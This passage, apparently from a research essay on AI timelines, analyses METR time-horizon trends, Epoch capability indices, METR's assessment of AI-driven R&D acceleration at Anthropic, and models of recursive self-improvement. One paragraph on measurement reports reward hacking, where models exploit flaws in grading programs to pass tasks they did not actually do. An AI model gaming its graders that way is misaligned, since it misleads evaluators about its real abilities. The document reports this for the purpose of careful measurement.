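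Todd reports that Epoch sees a faster trend in the index beginning in early 2024. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report.

These points have no natural meaning, but the writer Ramez Naam relates them to task length in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon came with a rise of about five points. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points every 3.7 months.

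These results are close to METR's recent doubling times, but they are only partly independent evidence because the conversion rule comes from METR's measurements. They are most useful for the period after spring 2026, when METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. The index suggests progress continued at about the same pace.

Claude Mythos Preview briefly looked like a break from this trend. It showed about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index, but outside estimates placed it on trend on Epoch's version. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's figures, so both comparisons used the same data. Both can be right, because Anthropic had been behind its rivals and could have made a large jump while staying on the industry's trend.

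Forecasting a date for AGI is harder with the ECI than with time horizons, because nobody knows which ECI score would correspond to matching skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. With time horizons, forecasters can at least debate whether a year-long task is the right threshold.

### Todd's case that progress will continue through 2028

Extending a trend makes sense only if its causes continue. In 2025, Todd argued that four kinds of improvement were driving AI progress and that all could continue until 2028, and perhaps until 2032.

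One driver is pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. Todd estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and that better methods made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together these gave about twelvefold growth a year, or about 250,000-fold over five years. That is close to the 300,000-fold increase he estimated between GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4. He therefore expected another increase of that size by around 2028.

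Companies also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. They give a model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions, and adjust it to make the behavior that led to correct answers more likely. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1, trained this way, scored about 70%, roughly the same as people with PhDs in the relevant fields. Todd estimated that the reinforcement learning for one leading model, DeepSeek-R1, had cost only about $1 million. The largest companies could afford to spend a thousand times as much.

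Progress also comes from giving models more time to think. Todd estimated that GPT-4o could think usefully for about a minute, and o1 for the equivalent of about an hour. A company can also run a model many times on the same problem and choose the most common answer. Agent scaffolding, the last of the four drivers, is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in many steps.

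Todd did not expect these trends to continue indefinitely. Like the forecasters who expect AGI either before 2030 or much later, he thought growth in money, computing power and research staff would run into limits around that year. He also accepted that AI might keep improving at well-defined problems without ever becoming good at vague ones that depend on a lot of context.

So far, progress has been faster than the trend he used. His 2025 extrapolation reached tasks lasting several weeks in 2028, so a one-week horizon in September 2026 is well ahead of it. This supports his claim that the drivers of progress had not run out, but it doesn't show that they will last another two years.

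Reinforcement learning may have given the trend only a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 figures, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing power. A company that devotes 1% of its computing power to reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by fifty without buying more chips, while one that already devotes half can only double it. If the faster growth since 2024 came mostly from raising this share, the seven-month trend may be a better guide to 2028 than the 89-day trend. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no return to the slower trend yet.

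### How precise the measurements are

METR has few long tasks. In the January 2026 set, 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. It relied on estimates for the rest. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

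The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only successful attempts, so if five people try a task and two finish it in three hours, the three failures don't affect the average. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

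However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. An error that affects all the tasks equally moves the line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or five months on the four-month trend, which is much less than the 29 months between the fastest and slowest trends. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would change the slope. If METR had given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, their times would make those tasks look too short.

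The results also depend on how METR treats cheating. AI models sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs, then decides how to score them. Suppose a model passes 60% of its eight-hour tasks, but a quarter of those passes involve cheating. Its 50% horizon is above eight hours if METR counts them as successes, but below eight hours if METR counts them as failures, because its success rate drops to 45%. As models get better at finding such flaws, the way METR scores these runs could affect the trend as well as individual scores.

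A 50% success rate would also be too low for an employee, although AI that fails half the time is still useful when someone can quickly check its work and run it again. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an early 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

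Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours. Reaching a working year from there takes about nine doublings instead of seven, so requiring 80% reliability delays the date by about six months on the 89-day trend, eight months on the four-month trend and fourteen months on the seven-month trend. METR can't say how much longer 99% reliability would take, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

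### Tasks that a computer can grade

METR chose tasks that a computer could grade automatically, unlike most real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. He points to differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize mistakes. METR also found that models did much worse on less structured tasks.

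When a task's answers are easy to check, companies can train models on it with reinforcement learning, and a model can check its own work as it goes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, describes how an AI writes a set of tests for the program it is building, changes the program, runs the tests and repeats. The AI may make many poor decisions, but the tests reveal most of them before they do much harm.

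Greenblatt estimated in March 2026 that AI had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is around 20 or more times its horizon on METR's tasks. When he had AI work on two very large software projects, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. A similar setup did between a few days' and just over a week's worth of work on an AI research task where progress was harder to find. The AI struggled to come up with good ideas and to decide which to pursue.

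An AI system doesn't have one horizon for all work. Its horizon may be years on one kind of software project and hours on another, and it is shorter still on many real company tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, AI agents completed only 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

A shorter time horizon in some fields would not matter much if horizons grew at the same rate in all of them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared results in fields including science, mathematics, robotics and self-driving. The horizons differed greatly, but most grew at rates similar to the original trend of doubling every seven months. If AI's horizon on work requiring judgement were 100 times shorter than on METR's tasks, but also doubled every four months, it would lag by a little over two years.

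But Greenblatt thinks AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. If so, the lag would grow every year, and AI could complete year-long software projects in 2028 and still be well short of AGI. The choice between short and medium forecasts therefore depends more on how far progress on checkable work carries over to other work than on the exact doubling time.

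METR's November update is an early attempt to find out. Its new tests included designing AI evaluations that METR's researchers would find useful and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

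These tests are evidence against AI already being close to matching skilled people at judgement. They are little help in predicting when it will, because two tests in one month can't show how fast AI is improving. METR would have to repeat them on several generations of models before anyone could draw a trend line for judgement like the one for coding.

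## Measurements from inside AI companies

Figures from inside three AI companies became public in autumn 2026 and seem to support opposite forecasts. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Data from OpenAI and Google, however, suggest that AI is dependable only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes or less.

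Forecasts that extend older trends may give dates that are too late if AI has already doubled the pace of its own development. But if nobody can trust AI with a half-hour task, an AI that does a researcher's whole job looks much further away.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and figures on training compute, the efficiency of its algorithms, staffing, code and spending on AI agents. METR also saw staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

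The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

METR had reason to expect a smaller change, because research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and much of AI progress depends on computing power, which researchers cannot increase by working faster. A large acceleration would therefore need a remarkable increase in something else. After seeing the internal data, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They still disagreed, and METR says it would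 not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

That wider range is a judgement based on everything METR saw, whereas the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes only the statistical uncertainty in one index.

### How much the doubling depends on the comparison

The statistical interval also doesn't account for the choice of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. At 1.4, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take about eight and a half months; at 1.1 it would take eleven, a speedup few people would notice.

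For AGI timelines, the 1.4 figure may be more relevant than the 1.9 figure, because AGI will arrive when the best model in the industry is good enough, whichever company builds it. Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

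The newest models have a large effect on the estimate. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that were still unreleased. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that these models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. The newest models should pull the estimate upwards if AI's contribution is growing, but three unusually good models at the end of a one-year series would have the same effect.

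METR could also be underestimating the acceleration. Some of the growth rates it saw had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

Whether the true figure is just above or just below two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

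The published numbers make this a close call, since METR's estimate of 1.9 is almost two and very uncertain in both directions. But the policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* earlier rate, and METR compared the past year with a period that may have been slow.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is an informed guess, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have improved its models over the same year without AI. METR inferred that rate from interviews, surveys and data on everything else that changed.

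The finding about training compute also doesn't account for the compute used in experiments. AI companies use some chips to train the models they intend to release and others to test new ideas. Extra chips for experiments could speed up research even if training runs grew no faster than before.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of another writer's analysis, describes one way to divide the credit for faster progress between research labour and computing power. The analysis assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *C* is the computing power available for research. If AI makes each researcher twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so a sensible company also doubles the computing power for experiments. The extra labour multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or about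 1.46, and the extra computing power by 2^0.45, or about 1.37, so together they double it.

By this estimate, 55% of the credit goes to AI and 45% to computing power. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute. This assumes Anthropic could get more computing power at a steady price. If each extra chip cost more than the last, Anthropic would have added less compute, and more of the credit would go to AI. According to the summary, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about two and a half times with every doubling.

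The table shows how much AI alone would have multiplied Anthropic's pace under each assumption.

| Overall acceleration | If AI caused 80% of the extra speed | If AI caused 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (near the bottom of METR's range) | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.9 times (the AECI estimate) | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 times (near the top of METR's range) | 2.6 times | 1.9 times |

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also think inputs other than AI matter. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Their explanation doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend money on research staff, data and experiments. But it makes the claim that AI caused four fifths of the change harder to accept.

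AI may have caused some of this extra spending, since a company has more reason to buy chips if its researchers can set up ten experiments in the time one used to take. An estimate of AI's effect over the past year could reasonably include those chips. For a forecast, it is better to count them separately, because a better model can immediately help build the next one, but someone still has to buy the chips.

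In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists other ways people have interpreted the doubling. It could be a one-time jump, or Anthropic could have got better at raising benchmark scores without its models improving as much in general. The company might also have shifted more of its training compute to reinforcement learning, which could raise scores on problems with checkable answers even if its total training compute had grown no faster. METR could look for such a shift because it had data on the compute used in each area of training, but outsiders can't.

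### Staff surveys and Anthropic's automation index

The Indian Express reported that in informal Slack polls at Anthropic, employees using the most capable internal model said on average that they got about 12 times as much done as they would without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

Infobae reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into them, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. Suppose staff work takes up half the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for experiments takes up the other half. If staff worked 12 times faster but experiments took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times faster. So the polls could be accurate and still consistent with METR's estimate.

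These employee estimates may well be inaccurate, though, because employees have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI, and some of that work is probably worth doing only because AI has made it easier. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, citing the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, gave a much lower outside estimate, that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, compared with 1.4 times at the start of 2026.

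Anthropic's R&D Automation Index records how large a role AI plays in each piece of research work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It had at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work, and was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

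The rise from 1% to 26% in six months looks dramatic partly because AL4 is a threshold. A large amount of work might have been just below it in February, so a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the total past it. The remaining work could be harder to move. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced.

Even if the index is accurate, the work that Claude leads can't by itself explain a doubling in the pace of research. If that 26% had stopped taking any human time, and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to make people about one and a half times as fast at the other 74%. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

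Measures of delegation also depend heavily on definitions. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude. Six months later, Claude led less than 1% of research and development, according to the index. The figures differ because the engineers were mainly delegating tedious chores, while the index covers all of Anthropic's research work.

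### Bottlenecks and missing evidence

METR looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute, or data. However, it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

Twelve months is also shorter than the period most forecasts cover. A forecast of AGI in 2029 depends on the acceleration continuing for two years beyond those twelve months, and by then the company may need far more chips and electricity than it does now.

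Readers can't check this part of the assessment. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any information not already public. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

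Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, given what the company says it is about to achieve.

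METR's work gives some evidence that Anthropic was not exaggerating its progress, even though the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR also reviewed the public risk report that Anthropic issued in August and a private version of it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models.

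Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, also relied substantially on evidence that was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* from May 2026. Later assessments may be easier to check because in October, under a separate arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, these employees can publish their findings without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

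For now, the benchmark trend deserves more trust than the rest of the assessment, because outsiders can partly check it by testing the models that Anthropic releases. They have to rely largely on METR's word for the 80% estimate and the finding on bottlenecks.

### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more detail about how well AI does its researchers' everyday work. In September 2026 it released monthly success rates from January to July for tasks of different lengths. In November it extended the series, added detail and revised the method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced its model Gemini 4 Argon.

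Naam calculates from these data that AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure is about 9 minutes. His OpenAI figure is higher than OpenAI's own because he allows for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. The METR chart and recent Epoch Capabilities Index scores would predict roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which he finds to be 33 and 41 times too long.

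Some of this gap is expected. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. If the companies' task lengths reflect the speed of their own experts, a full tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work would then have to explain.

A gap of this size delays a forecast less than readers may expect. Going from 16 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours takes a 626-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings. The table counts from October 2026 and includes a third starting point of two hours. This was probably about the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents that month, because they completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours.

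| Starting horizon | Doublings to a working month | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes (OpenAI, 80% success) | 9.3 | November 2029 (37 months) | March 2032 |
| 9 minutes (Google, 80% success) | 10.1 | February 2030 | September 2032 |
| About 2 hours (OpenAI, 50% success) | 6.4 | December 2028 | July 2030 |

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it adds only 20 months if horizons double every four months. On that assumption, Naam's figures are compatible with AI doing month-long research tasks reliably before 2030.

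His more damaging claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If the horizon doubled only once a year, AI would not reliably complete month-long tasks until early 2036, at the start of the medium range.

Four months at one company is a short record for estimating a growth rate. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to AI. As they come to trust it, they may give it harder tasks of the same length, so its success rate could stay flat even as its abilities improve. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, but it would be limited to tasks that someone can repeat and grade, the same limit that makes benchmarks less like real work.

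### How both findings can be true

AI that can't finish a project alone can still make the people working on it much faster. Suppose a researcher breaks an experiment into pieces that would each take a person 16 minutes, and gives them to an AI that succeeds 80% of the time. The researcher spends three minutes checking each attempt and asks for another if it fails. On average, each piece needs 1.25 attempts and takes just under four minutes of the researcher's time, so this part of the work goes about four times faster. The researcher still has to plan the experiment, notice the errors and decide what the result means.

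This only works when checking is much quicker than doing the task. If each check took 13 minutes, the AI would save no time. It also helps that a researcher can supervise several agents at once. Business Today reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working simultaneously on its most-used internal platform in August 2026.

The two findings also concern different kinds of work. AECI consists mostly of problems with clear answers, and METR says it is less certain how the acceleration affects broader and less well-specified tasks. OpenAI's and Google's figures come from ordinary requests, some vague and some impossible. An AI could therefore improve twice as fast on the benchmarks without improving twice as fast at the work researchers give it. In tests for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt found a similar divide between software that is easy to check and research that needs good ideas.

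METR studied Anthropic, whereas Naam uses hardly any of Anthropic's data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Nobody outside the companies can yet compare the acceleration in benchmark scores with success on everyday tasks at the same company over the same months.

METR's findings are stronger evidence about how fast the next few models will arrive, because AI assistance is enough to speed up research that people still direct. The data from OpenAI and Google are better evidence of how far AI is from replacing those people, since an automated researcher would have to plan its own experiments and catch its own mistakes over weeks. A forecast of AGI by 2029 depends on the faster benchmark progress carrying over to this less structured work. METR heard some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role at Anthropic. If that is right,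 success rates on OpenAI's longer tasks should also start to rise during 2027.

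## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

When better AI makes AI research faster, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research again. Whether this loop keeps accelerating or fades depends mainly on how much of the research AI can do and how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Forecasters have built mathematical models of the loop to estimate both. In November 2026, METR's finding about Anthropic led the team behind the best-known model to move their forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027.

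### The feedback equation

Most of these models start from an equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs. If *A* doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the compute. Let *L* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(−*b*) × *L*^*a*

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* describes how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double its pace. The exponent *b* describes how quickly research gets harder. If *b* is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve.

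While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, *L* depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The simplest assumption is that *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*a*−*b*), which increases over time only if *a* is larger than *b*. Forecasters usually express this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *a*/*b*.

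The table shows how long successive doublings of *A* would take if *b* were 1 and the first doubling took four months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 months | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 11 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 5.7 | 8 | 11.3 | 16 | 45 months |

In the bottom row, progress slows even though AI does all the research, so full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. In the top row, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 14 months.

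Growth can't literally become infinite on a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this would require the time needed to build and test each new generation of AI to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each generation always takes at least a few weeks, growth can be faster than exponential but remains finite.

*r* is also a poor guide to speed. If *b* were 0.2 instead of 1, an *r* of 1.5 would make each doubling only 7% shorter than the last, and five doublings would take more than 17 months. Speed also depends on the starting pace. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the loop with compute for experiments held constant, and treats the initial speed-up from automating research as a separate parameter. If automation made research ten times faster at the start, the five doublings in the bottom row would take 4.5 months instead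 of 45, so even a slowing loop could deliver years of progress within months.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, rising effort must exactly offset rising difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put *r* at about 1. They take software efficiency to have tripled each year, and assume that research effort, which includes staff and compute for experiments, also tripled.

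An estimate of exactly 1 is on the boundary between acceleration and slowdown, so a small error could change the conclusion. The paper lists other estimates of yearly progress in software, including 2.5 times for pretraining at the largest scale, and 3.5 times and 10 times for all training methods together. If effort still tripled each year, these estimates would give *r* values of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1.

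The growth of effort is uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know what share of spending it makes up. Including it would raise the growth of effort and lower *r*. Historical data therefore can't show whether fully automated research would accelerate, and estimates of *r* don't indicate when full automation will come.

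### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model also covers the period before full automation. It uses forecasts of compute and research staff, and estimates of how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is.

The model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, which determines how capable the best AI is. More capable AI can do more of the coding, so the company can prepare more experiments, up to the limit set by its computing power. Better research taste means the company learns more from each experiment. The authors think an experiment is about four times as valuable when it is chosen as well as the very best researchers would choose it, rather than as well as a typical one would. Together, these factors determine how fast software improves, and the model uses that improvement in its next step.

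In the simulation, AI first becomes an automated coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, and then equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The simulation ends with superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks.

By August 2026, the authors preferred to forecast when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model also includes AI speeding up its own improvement during that time.

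Once the automated coder exists, the number of experiments depends mostly on chips, and further acceleration has to come mainly from better research taste. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who also worked on the model, chose settings under which improving taste alone kept progress accelerating in 38% of simulations. Whether taste alone can keep progress accelerating is this model's equivalent of whether *r* is above 1.

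### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's report on Anthropic. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

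METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. It gives an overall acceleration of 1.9 times, and METR attributes 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. That share is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues call this the AI-attributable acceleration and calculate that it is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

In the formula that Barlark described, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so researchers would have to become 2.6 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7-fold if their computing power stayed the same. They would need a still larger boost if part of that progress came from bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly provide.

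Kokotajlo's August settings gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. Those settings assumed that AI only doubled the speed of coding, which is one part of research. The December 2025 model had also put the arrival of the automated coder three to five years later than the authors' previous model, partly because they had lowered their estimates of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated. Other forecasters expected little acceleration too. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

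When the December model came out, one of its authors wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that he was eager to compare its predictions with real data on speed-ups before full automation. METR's report provided the first detailed data of this kind, and the model's predictions matched it poorly. The authors have considered changing the model's settings and structure but haven't reached firm conclusions about what went wrong.

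The surprise should also have made them somewhat more doubtful of METR's estimate. Suppose someone fully trusted the model's 4% and thought METR was six times as likely to report such an acceleration if it was real as if it wasn't. After reading the report, that person should put the chance that it was real at only 20%. The authors' new forecasts make sense only if the authors trusted the model much less, or consider METR's evidence much stronger.

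### What each extrapolation predicts

Lifland and colleagues compare several simple extrapolations with their full model.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the settings |
| Extend the growth in productivity that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
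| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads or does alone | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method doesn't assume any further acceleration but still gives a date in 2027, because recent progress has been faster than the old trend. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive that year even if AI's contribution stopped growing. The second method gives the latest date. The authors think its assumption of exponential growth may be too cautious, but staff may exaggerate their gains.

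Davidson has published several models of the feedback loop. In his toy model, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if software can keep accelerating without more chips. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If the equation above holds with *r* greater than 1, each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the next would take six months and the one after that three, so all the doublings after the first would fit into one more year.

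This calculation is extremely sensitive to how much acceleration AI has caused. If AI multiplied the pace by *m* over the past year, the equation reaches infinity after another 1/(*m* − 1) years. The following dates count from October 2026 and assume that all of the acceleration came in the past year.

| AI-attributable acceleration | When the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| 2 times | October 2027 |
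| 1.7 times | March 2028 |
| 1.4 times | April 2029 |
| 1.2 times | October 2031 |
| 1.1 times | October 2036 |

METR's evidence supports a wide part of this range. If AI accounts for 44% of an overall acceleration of 1.9 times, instead of 80%, the acceleration attributable to AI is 1.4 times, and that change alone delays the date by 13 months. At 1.1 times, the same equation gives a date on the edge of the medium range. If *r* is below 1, it gives no such date.

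The February 2027 result deserves the least weight. It comes from keeping the model's existing settings and discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. In a typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. The model produces a large early acceleration most easily when AI has good taste, so this filtering favours simulations in which little remains to automate.

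The real acceleration may have had a different cause, such as coding help being worth more than the model assumes. In that case the surviving simulations match METR's number for the wrong reason, and their dates are too early. Greenblatt's experiments, in which AI struggled to choose good research ideas, support this explanation, as does METR's finding that none of the evaluations AI designed were useful. However, early results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The model's forecasts became later when its simulations had to match a smaller acceleration, of 1.2 times, in May 2026.

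### Whether experiments need too much compute

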